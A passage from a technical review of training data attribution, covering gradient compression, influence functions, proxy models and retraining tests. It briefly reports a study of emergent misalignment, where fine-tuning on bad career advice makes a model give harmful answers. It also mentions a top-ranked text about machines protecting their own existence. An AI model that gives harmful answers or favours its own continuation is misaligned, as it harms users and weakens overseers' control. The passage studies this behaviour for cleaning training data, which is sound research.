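A simple test is to repeat the calculation with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the top documents change completely, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) similarly plots its scores for a range of damping values, using a toy model whose Hessian has several eigenvalues at or near zero. The choice of checkpoint should be tested in the same way. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the training stage used to compute the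 scores is also a setting, and that researchers have largely overlooked its effect.

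## Compressing gradients and narrowing the search

Even with a good approximation of the curvature matrix, each score also needs the gradient of a training item. A gradient has one number per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 2 GB at two bytes per number, so the gradients of a billion documents would fill 2 exabytes, or two million one-terabyte disks. Recomputing the gradients for each query instead of storing them would require another pass through the whole corpus.

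Researchers can compress each document's gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, or compute gradients for only some documents. At 65,536 numbers each, a billion compressed gradients take up 131 TB.

### Random projection

Gradients enter the scores only through dot products, which random projection roughly preserves. A simple projection gives each entry of a training gradient g a random plus or minus sign and adds up the results. It does the same to the query's gradient h, using the same signs, and the product of the two sums estimates the dot product of g and h. For g = (3, 1) and h = (1, 2), the true dot product is 5. If the two signs are equal, the estimate is 4 × 3 = 12, and if they differ, it is 2 × (−1) = −2. These cases are equally likely, so the estimate is 5 on average.

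This works for vectors of any length. When an entry of g meets the matching entry of h, their shared sign appears twice and cancels out, so these terms add up to g · h. All the other terms have random signs and average to zero. A projection to k dimensions repeats the procedure with k independent sets of signs and averages the products. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is about

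‖g‖‖h‖/√k

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. With k = 65,536, the typical error is 1/256, or 0.4%, of the product of the two lengths. That is small for very similar gradients, but most documents are only weakly related to a query. Among a billion unrelated documents, the largest chance error would be about six times the typical one, or 2.3%. A document whose gradient has a cosine (the dot product divided by both lengths) of 0.02 with the query's could therefore rank below unrelated documents.

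The formula also covers only plain dot products, whereas an influence function includes the inverse of the curvature matrix. In practice, programs compute the curvature matrix from the projected gradients, which makes it small enough to invert. But a few directions with very large gradients can produce projection errors that hide the flat directions, which the inverse should amplify.

### Treating the network as a linear model

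TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, combines random projection with a linear approximation of the network around its final parameters. For a classifier, it explains the output log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right class. The loss is a simple function of this output, so the linearized network is a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of removing an item from a logistic regression. A simplified version of it gives the score of item i:

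φᵀ (Σ φⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ is the projected gradient of the query's output, φᵢ is the same for item i, and the sum runs over the training items. The last factor gives less weight to items that the model already predicts confidently. Removing the inverse matrix lowered the LDS on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 from 0.499 to 0.056.

TRAK also averages its scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. On the two-class task, this raised the LDS from 0.096 with one model to 0.516 with 100. Training 100 copies of a large language model is impractical, but checkpoints from fewer runs can partly replace separate models. On the full CIFAR-10 task, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

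On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.271 in 20 minutes using 20 models, while datamodels fitted to 5,000 models reached 0.199 in 2,500 minutes. Datamodels can overtake TRAK with many more runs. Increasing the number of projection dimensions improved TRAK only up to a point, after which accuracy fell. Park and colleagues suspect that a small projection also keeps the method from fitting noise.

A method that works on a small test can fail on a large corpus. Chang and colleagues used TRAK to find sentences that state a given fact, and scored it by the average of 1/rank for the first correct sentence. The score was 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per fact but 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. They mainly blame two details of the method: it applies the factor 1 − p to whole passages instead of single tokens, and it doesn't correct for the length of the gradients.

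### Projecting inside each layer

The random matrix can be a bigger problem than the gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a projection to about 4,000 dimensions, it would fill 128 TB. Park and colleagues avoid storing it by generating the random numbers as needed. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more efficient solution called LoGra.

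Like K-FAC, LoGra works with a layer's inputs x and output derivatives d. It projects x and d each with its own small matrix and multiplies the short vectors that result, so the program never has to build the full gradient. The projection matrices for the 8-billion-parameter model take up 1 GB.

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC recomputed the training gradients for each batch of queries and scored 12 query-text pairs per second. LoGra read its gradients from a 3.5 TB store and scored 79,000 pairs per second. For 256 queries, EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours. At the measured speeds, LoGra would take about 59 GPU-hours to build the store and less than two more to answer the queries.

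On three small benchmarks with retraining, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. LoGra's matrices can be random, or they can be chosen to keep the directions in which x and d tend to be largest. Choosing them this way improved the scores on two image tasks but not for GPT-2. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) also found random matrices slightly better on a small transformer.

### What compression costs

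LoRIF, introduced in January 2026, compresses the gradients further. Suppose LoGra reduces a document's gradient at one layer to a table of 256 × 256 numbers. Such tables are often close to a single column multiplied by a single row, so LoRIF stores only the column and the row, which takes 512 numbers instead of 65,536. It can use the saved space for a larger projection. The full curvature matrix would then no longer fit in memory, so LoRIF keeps only the matrix's strongest directions and treats the others as equally flat.

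*LoRIF* compares stores of different sizes, all for GPT-2 trained on about 233,000 blocks of Wikipedia text. The times below are for answering 487 queries and exclude building the store.

| Method | Storage | Time | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF | 4 GiB | 3 s | 0.139 |
| LoGra | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
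| LoRIF | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |

Compression can greatly reduce accuracy. LoGra's smallest store achieves about a third of EK-FAC's LDS, and even the largest stores don't quite match it. The smallest LoGra store uses about 165 KB per text, slightly more than the 131 KB in the example of a billion documents. A 131 TB store of that kind might therefore be feasible but not very accurate, although the number of dimensions needed probably varies with the model and the query.

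Retraining larger models would have taken too much compute, so the experimenters used Chang and colleagues' test, which takes one extra training step for each retrieved text. With OLMo-3-7B, LoGra used a 1,639 GiB store, and the texts it retrieved raised the probability of the query's answer by 0.55% on average. LoRIF's texts raised it by 0.50% with an 81 GiB store and by 0.99% with a 647 GiB store. With Apertus-70B and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the increase was 0.39% for LoRIF and 0.18% for LoGra, and LoRIF's store was about a quarter smaller.

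In a small test, the experimenters also trained GPT-2 on 1,024 examples and removed 50 of them one at a time, using 50 pairs of seeds to average out the noise. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, ran into the same limit on a full pretraining corpus. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, the quality of its results had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, quality was still improving, but the stored gradients already took up 87 TB.

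### Scaling and normalizing gradients

TrackStar adjusts the gradients to make each stored number more informative. Before projection, it divides each entry by √v, the optimizer's record of how large that parameter's gradients usually are, to keep a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the projection. After projection, it applies a curvature matrix computed partly from the training data and partly from the queries. The query part reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as the wording of a prompt template. Finally, it divides every gradient by its length, so the score is a cosine instead of a dot product.

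The last adjustment, normalization, had the largest effect. In the search through 365 million web passages, one extra training step on the top results from an unnormalized version raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.04%. Normalizing increased this to 1.95%, and adding the curvature matrix increased it to 2.11%. Without normalization, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages. TrackStar adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, so long passages tend to have large gradients and so large dot products with many queries.

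Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had the opposite problem in *LESS*. They averaged over tokens, which gave short answers the largest gradients. Dot products therefore favoured short training examples, which led to worse models, so they also switched to cosine similarity.

LESS selects data for fine-tuning a model towards a particular skill. It trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the candidate examples, using LoRA, and saves four checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it compares the gradient of a few examples of the target skill with the update that Adam would make for each candidate. It adds up the cosine similarities across checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, much as TracInCP does with dot products. With 270,000 candidates and 8,192 numbers per gradient, the stored gradients for all four checkpoints take up only about 18 GB at two bytes per number.

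Training on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest often gave better results than training on all of them. A small model could also be used to select data for a larger model or one from another family. These results are good evidence that LESS selects useful data, but weaker evidence that its scores measure the effect of removing an example from one particular model.

Normalization also changes what a score means. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), document X's is (10, 100) and document Y's is (2, 0). Ignoring curvature, the dot products are 10 for X and 2 for Y, so removing X should change the query's loss five times as much. But the cosines are about 0.1 for X and 1 for Y, so Y ranks higher. Most of X's effect is on other behaviour, and a document like X will tend to have a high dot product with every query. Cosines are therefore better for finding documents specifically related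 to the query, but estimating the effect of removing a document requires the dot product. Cosines also aren't in units of loss, so their sum doesn't estimate the effect of removing a group of documents.

Choe and colleagues made a similar correction in their language model experiments because unnormalized scores often ranked outliers with large gradients first. They divided each text's score by a measure of the text's influence on its own loss. In effect, this ranks texts by how much they affect the query for a given amount of overall change to the model.

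Chang and colleagues found that normalization raised the average effect of the top results, even though it penalizes documents with large overall effects. They concluded that it removes noise from the scores. That benefit may not extend to predicting the effects of removing documents. In the GPT-2 experiments above, TrackStar had an LDS of 0.262 with a 575 GiB store, compared with 0.312 for LoGra at the same size. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap may not come from normalization.

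### Shortlists and samples

A developer can avoid most of the gradient computations by scoring only a shortlist, for example the 10,000 documents that share the most words with the query. Grosse and colleagues did this for some of their queries. But an influential document with different wording never gets a score, and no one can tell from the results that it is missing. The shortlist also biases the study towards finding that models learn from text that resembles their output.

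Park and colleagues showed that resemblance can be a poor guide to which texts influence a model's answers. They fine-tuned a small language model on short encyclopedia texts, chose facts that it then answered correctly, and retrained it with different sets of texts removed. Removing the texts ranked highest by TRAK lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with only 10% for the texts ranked as most similar by BM25 and 12% for the texts labelled as stating the facts.

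In the study by Chang and colleagues, 38% of TrackStar's top results didn't contain any part of the answer. Some of these could still make a shortlist because they share words with the question. Neither study tested how many influential documents a long shortlist would miss. One way to check is to score a random sample of documents from outside the shortlist and see whether any would have ranked near the top.

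Random sampling avoids the bias towards similar wording but misses most of the corpus. Suppose ten documents out of a billion matter for a query, and a developer scores a random 10 million. The sample has a 90% chance of containing none of the ten. Sampling is better suited to questions about kinds of data, such as whether code or news has more influence on average.

When Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama 3, they scored one billion tokens, 0.007% as many as the 15 trillion in the model's training data. They also had to assume that most of this text was in the training data. Some of the top-ranked texts had no visible connection to the output, and Choe and colleagues suggest that the sample may have lacked anything more relevant.

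Once the gradients are stored, the library by Quirke and colleagues can narrow the search with an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which groups similar gradients so that a query is compared with only some of them. This can also miss relevant documents, but it selects candidates by their gradients instead of their words. It speeds up only the queries, because the program must still compute every gradient first.

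### Storing, streaming or recording during training

A program can compare a document's gradient with many queries while it is in memory, so batching queries avoids recomputing the gradient for each one. Memory limits the size of the batch. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one uncompressed query gradient takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number, and EK-FAC could handle only four queries at a time in the Llama 3 test. Grosse and colleagues fitted more queries into memory by storing low-rank versions of the query gradients. If only the average effect on a set of queries matters, a program can average their gradients and treat them as one query.

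A developer who knows all the queries in advance can stream the corpus, computing each document's gradient, saving its scores for those queries and then deleting the gradient. Quirke and colleagues point out that this needs little storage and no lossy compression, even for a very large corpus. But each later batch of queries requires another pass through the corpus.

Storing gradients is better for repeated use. At the prices Choe and colleagues give, about $4 per GPU-hour and $0.03 per terabyte-hour of storage, their 3.5 TB store would cost about $920 a year, while the 11,300 GPU-hours that EK-FAC needs for 256 queries would cost $45,000. Reading the store then becomes the bottleneck. In the GPT-2 experiment, LoGra spent 96% of its 211 seconds loading gradients, so LoRIF's smaller files also make it faster.

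The training program already computes what these methods need, so it can save compressed gradients during training. Nautival did this while fine-tuning language models with LoRA. Recording the gradients and curvature statistics added 2.6% to the training time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. LoGra's software added 10.7% and 27.0% for the same work. On a small transformer, the two had almost the same LDS, 0.641 and 0.639. On a language model with 160 million parameters, retraining was so noisy that LDS couldn't distinguish between any of the methods.

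Unlike In-Run Data Shapley, this approach lets the developer choose the queries later. But each gradient comes from the model as it was when it trained on that item, so the store mixes gradients from many versions of the model.

### The price of a full corpus

Chang and colleagues scored every passage in the 160 billion tokens of pretraining data for their 8-billion-parameter model against 5,415 factual queries. They report the size of the store but not the computing time. At the speed Choe and colleagues measured for Llama 3, which is about the same size, a pass over that many tokens would take about 9,500 GPU-hours and cost $38,000.

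Most current models train on far more text. Choe and colleagues estimate that a full gradient pass for a large language model often costs more than $1 million. At the speed they measured, a pass over Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 890,000 GPU-hours, or $3.5 million.

Storage could cost even more. At 3.5 TB per billion tokens, the store would take up about 52 petabytes and cost $14 million a year. A twentyfold reduction, like LoRIF's smallest store for OLMo-3-7B, would cut the annual cost to about $700,000. But LoRIF still needs the full gradient pass, and its tests on large models covered only fine-tuning data.

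## Tracing a smaller, partial or redesigned model instead

Even with compressed gradients, scoring a whole corpus takes a gradient pass over every document, so researchers often trace something easier than the model they care about, such as a smaller model, a few layers, or only the last stage of training. The smoother recipes and short windows in the section on differentiation are also substitutions of this kind. The scores are useful only if the original model depends on its data in the same way as the substitute does.

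### Smaller models

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether small "proxy" models respond to data as large ones do. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. They also trained the smaller models on fewer tokens, so the 57-million-parameter model used 1/175 as much computation as the largest.

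Datasets that gave the 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the largest model. Small models could be informative even on tests where they answered no better than chance. The agreement weakened on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, when the small model had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computation. Even when average losses agreed, the 57-million-parameter model's losses on many individual SQuAD questions were poor predictors of the largest model's.

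Two whole datasets differ far more than two training sets that are identical except for one document. Khaddaj and colleagues tested scores for individual items using image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores with networks of different widths and used those scores to predict how the widest network would respond to retraining. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with the widest network's own scores and never fell below 0.19, even with scores from networks 1,000 times smaller.

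A small proxy was almost as good as the real model for computing TRAK scores, but neither predicted retraining well. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate method might lose more accuracy when applied to a proxy. Their data-selection experiment also suggests a tighter limit on how small a proxy can be. When proxies chose the training data for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's computation fell to a quarter of the large model's.

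Training settings can matter as much as size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data. The ranking from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained at a common learning rate was very different from the ranking from a one-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. Slightly raising the small model's learning rate reversed the order of one pair of datasets.

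A single training step shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient of a dataset's loss, a step with learning rate η lowers the validation loss φ by about

η ∇φ · g − (η²/2) gᵀH_φ g

Suppose ∇φ · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, while gᵀH_φ g is 20 for A and 10 for B. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0090 and B by 0.0085. At η = 0.03, A lowers it by 0.0210 and B by 0.0225, so B is now better.

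Training the proxy with a tiny learning rate makes the second term negligible. This raised the rank correlation between the two models to above 0.95. The method suits a developer choosing between datasets, but the experiment didn't test scores for single documents.

### What changes with size

Grosse and colleagues saw a shift from shared phrases at 810 million parameters to shared themes at 52 billion, which suggests that a proxy could miss the more abstract influences on a large model. *Under the Influence* (2026) found a similar change among small GPT-2 models. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", influence functions surfaced more related grammatical structures as the models got larger.

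A smaller model can also go through the same changes at different times. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data. The broad patterns were similar, but several transitions that happened midway through training in larger models came later in smaller ones. A checkpoint halfway through a proxy's training may therefore correspond to an earlier stage of the large model's.

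Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested transfer between models by retraining. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that share. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each result came from 12 training runs.

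The researchers then computed scores with models from three families. Filtering a model's data with another model's scores still helped, but the model's own scores worked best. The examples scored as harmful were broadly the same across models, but the most influential examples differed. A proxy can therefore help clean a dataset even if it can't reliably identify the examples that mattered most to a particular model.

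### Some of the layers

If the curvature matrix treats layers separately, an influence score is a sum with one term per layer, so leaving out layers can change how documents rank. Suppose document X scores +5 in the first layer and −4 in the second, and document Y scores +2 and +1. Y has the higher total, 3 against 1, but X ranks higher if only the first layer is counted.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of leaving out the attention layers. EK-FAC influence scores that covered both the attention and the MLP layers had a rank correlation of 0.612 with scores computed by the conjugate gradient method. With the MLP layers alone, the correlation was 0.523. Neither figure measures agreement with retraining, and the model was tiny, with about 1.6 million parameters in its attention and MLP layers.

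Bao and colleagues conclude that attention holds 25% of the analysed parameters but contributes only 14.5% of the total influence. The 14.5% figure matches the relative fall in the correlation, (0.612 − 0.523)/0.612, which isn't a share of influence. Scoring 500 candidates took 2.6 seconds instead of 3.6, a modest saving.

Researchers disagree about which layers to keep. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) recommended the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model, on the grounds that gradients from different examples cancel out less there. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this by adding noise to training data, removing the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, and retraining. The amount of cancellation did not reliably predict the retrained models' accuracy. In the larger models, early and middle attention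 layers usually worked better than the embeddings, and the final classification layer generally did worst. For Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10–15% higher than the worst. For Llama 3.2 1B, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random.

Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with one another. How the scores were combined also mattered. Instead of averaging them, Vitel and Chhabra let each layer and validation example vote for the training examples to remove. With voting, one method's scores from Mistral's final layer rose from twelfth to first among the settings compared. This makes it hard to say that a layer is uninformative in itself.

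The choice of layers can even change what a study seems to find about generalisation. In the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found influence spread across all the layers. Scores from the middle third were higher for texts related to the query in theme, while those from the lower and upper thirds were higher for texts that shared its words. For a query about a superintelligent machine, a passage about machines protecting their own existence ranked first in the middle layers. In the upper layers, a text on business organisations that "survive and thrive" ranked higher. This comparison covered only the 10,000 sequences that scored highest with all layers, so it doesn't show what a search with the middle layers alone would miss.

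### A small adapter

The small matrices that LoRA trains are together called an adapter. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, an adapter of rank 32 has about 655,000 parameters, 1% of the layer's 67 million. Gradients for the adapter alone have correspondingly few entries.

If the developer fine-tuned the model with LoRA, these gradients cover every parameter that changed, so nothing is lost when the question is about fine-tuning data. This was the case in the bad-advice experiments and in MAGIC's test on Gemma-2B. But if the developer updated all the parameters, scores from an adapter trained for attribution describe how the data would affect a different training run.

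No published test seems to compare adapter scores and full-parameter scores with the results of full fine-tuning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. To limit computation, it used only LoRA, and it cautions that the patterns may differ for other parameters. Paulo and colleagues note that emergent misalignment appears with both full fine-tuning and very small adapters. However, different examples can cause the same behaviour in two runs.

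The choice of parameters also matters within an adapter. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divided an adapter for the image generator Stable Diffusion into 128 groups of parameters and found that the LDS varied substantially between them. The pattern was similar across datasets and attribution methods, so a developer could use one dataset to learn which groups to rely on, then apply the result to others.

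### Fine-tuning with pretraining held fixed

To save compute, researchers often trace a model's behaviour only to its fine-tuning data. They take the pretrained model as the starting point, and the scores estimate what would have happened if that model had been fine-tuned without a given item. This is a legitimate causal question, but a narrower one than where the behaviour came from.

For example, one theory of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning on bad advice activates harmful personas the model learned during pretraining. Fine-tuning scores can show which examples activated such a persona, but not which pretraining documents the model learned it from. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented facts, which no pretraining document could have contained.

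Even for the narrower question, the scores don't always predict the effect of removal. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that made four language models decline unanswerable questions more often or less often. Deleting the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest scores, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had much stronger effects than rewriting random ones, so the scores were still useful for choosing which examples to change. Removal may have worked better for Paulo and colleagues partly because they removed 20% of the data and averaged over 12 runs.

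### From pretraining data to a fine-tuned model

A multi-stage influence function estimates how a pretraining document affects a model after fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues treat fine-tuning as if it minimised its own loss L plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters θₚ:

L(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θₚ‖²

Removing a pretraining document would shift θₚ, and the penalty pulls the fine-tuned parameters part of the way along. Let H_p and H_f be the Hessians of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses, and θ_f the fine-tuned parameters. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating, as for the ordinary influence function, gives a score proportional to

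∇φ(θ_f)ᵀ (H_f + αI)⁻¹ H_p⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θₚ)

The right-hand part is the shift in the pretrained model. The next inverse matrix describes how much of it survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ, that share is α/(σ + α). With α = 0.01, half survives where σ is 0.01, but only 1% where σ is 1. (SOURCE also passes the first stage's effects through the second, but it uses the actual learning rate and number of steps instead of a penalty.)

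Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. Bao and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that, in two pairs of models, fine-tuning moved the parameter vector by no more than 8% of its original length. This supports the assumption that the two models are close, but doesn't show that the penalty describes how one model would respond to a change in the other.

They tested the method by searching for sentences that state the facts in a fine-tuned model's answers. With little damping, it found them more often than an ordinary influence function computed on the fine-tuned model alone. With more damping, both methods performed about as well as gradient dot products. They confirmed that 97% of the answers appeared somewhere in the pretraining data, but this doesn't establish that the model learned them from the sentences in the test.

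In their case study, the model Dolly answered China when asked where fortune cookies originated. The top-ranked Wikipedia article explains that fortune cookies aren't a Chinese tradition and that a similar cookie came from Kyoto. The article is clearly relevant, but without retraining it's hard to say whether it contributed to the wrong answer.

### Reversing the question

One can train the model on an output and see which training items' losses change, instead of measuring how each training item affects the output. The mirrored influence hypothesis is that the two methods give similar answers.

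For influence functions, this follows from the symmetry of the curvature matrix H. A small step on the query changes the parameters by an amount proportional to H⁻¹∇φ. The loss on item i then changes in proportion to ∇ℓᵢᵀH⁻¹∇φ, which equals ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. For each training item, the program has to compute only the loss, not its gradient.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps, one towards the output and the other away from it. They use a simplified curvature matrix that treats every parameter separately. A training item's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

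In the two-step run, training ended at θ = 1.75, and the query's loss is lowest at θ = 2. Moving θ by 0.1 in each direction gives copies at 1.85 and 1.65. The loss on a is 0.361 at 1.85 and 0.211 at 1.65, so a scores 0.15, the absolute difference. The loss on b is 0.661 at 1.85 and 0.911 at 1.65, so b scores 0.25. These scores have the same ratio as the sizes of the influence function's estimates, −0.094 and +0.156. As with the influence function, the sign is wrong for a. Moving θ towards 2 raises the loss on a, which wrongly suggests that a did harm. Taking the absolute value hides this error, but also removes any indication of whether an item helped.

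To test the method, Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books. They gave each model one extra training step on the 20 highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the query text changed in either direction. On Wikipedia, the average change was 77% for their method, 68% for BM25 and 10% for TrackStar. For each of four generated texts, they also retrained the book model without the passages their method ranked highest. The loss on those texts rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by other methods. This is direct evidence about the effect of removing passages, but it comes from only four texts and a model trained on 2 million tokens.

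Each query requires two passes through the corpus to compute losses. Each pass takes a third of the computation of training, so a query takes about two thirds of a training run if the model saw its data once. For the EngGPT2 run, one query would cost roughly €330,000. This is less than the cost of MAGIC, but new queries can't reuse the results.

*GUDA* briefly trains a finished image generator to unlearn a group of images, such as those in one artistic style, instead of retraining it without them. The result depends on how closely the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the group.

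### A model built for removal

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They redesigned the model instead of changing how influence is estimated. MIT's press release, *When AI art has no author*, describes the design as a "diffusion ensemble" of many smaller models that are each trained on a different slice of the data and generate images together. To remove a training image, the user switches off every member trained on it. The remaining members were not trained on the image, so the method needs no gradients, curvature matrix or retraining.

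The removal is exact, but it isn't quite the same as retraining the whole ensemble without the image, because switching off a member also discards what it learned from the rest of its slice. Removing a group of images, such as all the work of one artist, is possible only if enough members were trained on none of it.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, drawn from seven public collections, and compared them with 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. According to the press release, the ensembles generated images about as good as the ordinary models' by standard measures. The ensembles did poorly with little data but improved relative to the ordinary models as the datasets grew.

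### Attribution decay

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford produced all the alternatives that result from removing one piece of training data at a time. They define the *counterfactual radius* as the distance from the original image to the most different alternative. A small radius means no single removal changes the image much.

The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, an effect Dai and Gifford call *attribution decay*. With an exponent of −0.5, for example, a hundred times as much data would make the radius ten times smaller. The effect appeared whether they measured distance by pixels or by meaning, and in models that generate images from text prompts. It persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, so it doesn't arise only because one image is a smaller part of a larger dataset.

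Dai argues that if no single removal changes an output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one item. This follows if attribution means leave-one-out, but leave-one-out undervalues near-duplicates. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai considers whether a model trained without David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* could still produce something like it. Dai calls the case speculative but says it could, if traces such as parodies remained in the data. A Shapley value would divide the credit among the painting and its imitations, whereas leave-one-out would give each almost none.

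### From ensembles to ordinary models

An ensemble's design may limit the influence of any single image. If 10 of 100 members were trained on an image and the ensemble averages all their outputs, removing that image changes only those 10, and the other 90 keep the average close to its original value. In an ordinary model, every image changes the same parameters. The two kinds of model may therefore depend on their data differently, even if they produce images of similar quality.

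Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale to check for attribution decay without switching off ensemble members, and the decay appeared there too. This is the best evidence on this point, and it makes it unlikely that the effect comes only from the ensemble design. It doesn't show that the radius shrinks at the same rate in large ordinary models.

Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, a trade commentary, points out that the largest training set had 162,770 images, while commercial generators train on around a billion. It adds that commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. Those outputs probably depend on particular images, so Semafor's headline *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) is too broad.

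The experiments also covered only images. A language model may learn an obscure fact from a single document, even in a very large corpus. Where attribution decay does occur, it makes approximate methods harder to use as well as less necessary, because the effects they estimate shrink relative to the noise between training runs. A developer who wants exact removal has to adopt the ensemble design before training.

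## Checking the scores and choosing a method

A list of top-ranked documents can look plausible even when the scores behind it are wrong. Researchers can check the scores directly by retraining the model without some of its data and comparing the result with what the scores predicted. This is feasible for small models and many fine-tuning runs. For a large pretrained model, they have to rely on checks that take less compute, and a method can pass these without predicting how removing data would change the model.

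### The retraining test, step by step

The standard test produces the linear datamodeling score (LDS) defined at the start.

1. Choose the queries and express each as a number, such as the loss on a held-out text.
2. Decide whether the scores should predict one particular training run or the average over many runs.
3. Draw random subsets of the training data to remove, all the same size.
4. Retrain without each subset. To repeat a particular run, keep its starting values and data order, and give the removed items a weight of zero.
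5. For each query, compute the rank correlation between the retrained models' results and the predictions from the scores.
6. Average the correlations over the queries and put an interval on the average.

A bootstrap gives the 95% confidence interval. Each repetition draws a random sample of the retrained models, allowing repeats, that is the same size as the original set, and recomputes the average. After about a thousand repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these averages.

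The retrained models don't depend on the attribution method, so the quanda evaluation library's guide, *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, recommends saving their outputs once and reusing them for every method. Some retrained models are public, such as the 100 GPT-2 models in EleutherAI's *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k*, each fine-tuned on about 8,000 blocks of text with a random 1% left out. Anyone can test a new method on them without retraining, though the result applies only to that fine-tuning task. A user who also tunes damping on such models should set aside some queries and models for the final test.

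### How many models to retrain and how much data to remove

By default, quanda retrains 100 models. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for a single query when the measured correlation is 0.26.

| Retrained models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 12 | −0.37 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| 400 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| 1,600 | 0.21 to 0.31 |

Averaging over queries narrows the interval, but it is hard to predict how much because all the queries use the same retrained models. With 400 models and 50 queries, Quirke and colleagues report margins of ±0.015 for EK-FAC and ±0.039 for SOURCE. If the errors for different queries were independent, both margins would be about ±0.013. The reported margins don't include the uncertainty from the choice of queries.

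The score also depends on the share of data removed. If each subset leaves out a random share p of the items, the spread of the predicted effects is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.1 when p is 1% and 0.5 when p is 50%. Removing half the data instead of 1% therefore makes the spread about five times as large, so the effects are easier to distinguish from noise between runs. But a linear prediction becomes less accurate as more data is removed. When Ilyas and Engstrom varied the share from 1% to 20%, MAGIC's LDS started near 1 and fell, while the scores of TRAK and EK-FAC stayed below 0.4.

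### One fixed run or an average of runs

Suppose a method predicts the average effect of every removal perfectly, and the noise between runs is as large as the spread of the effects. If the tester retrains once per subset with a new seed, the correlation can be at most about 1/√2 = 0.71. Averaging ten seeds per subset raises the limit to 1/√1.1 = 0.95, even though the scores are no better.

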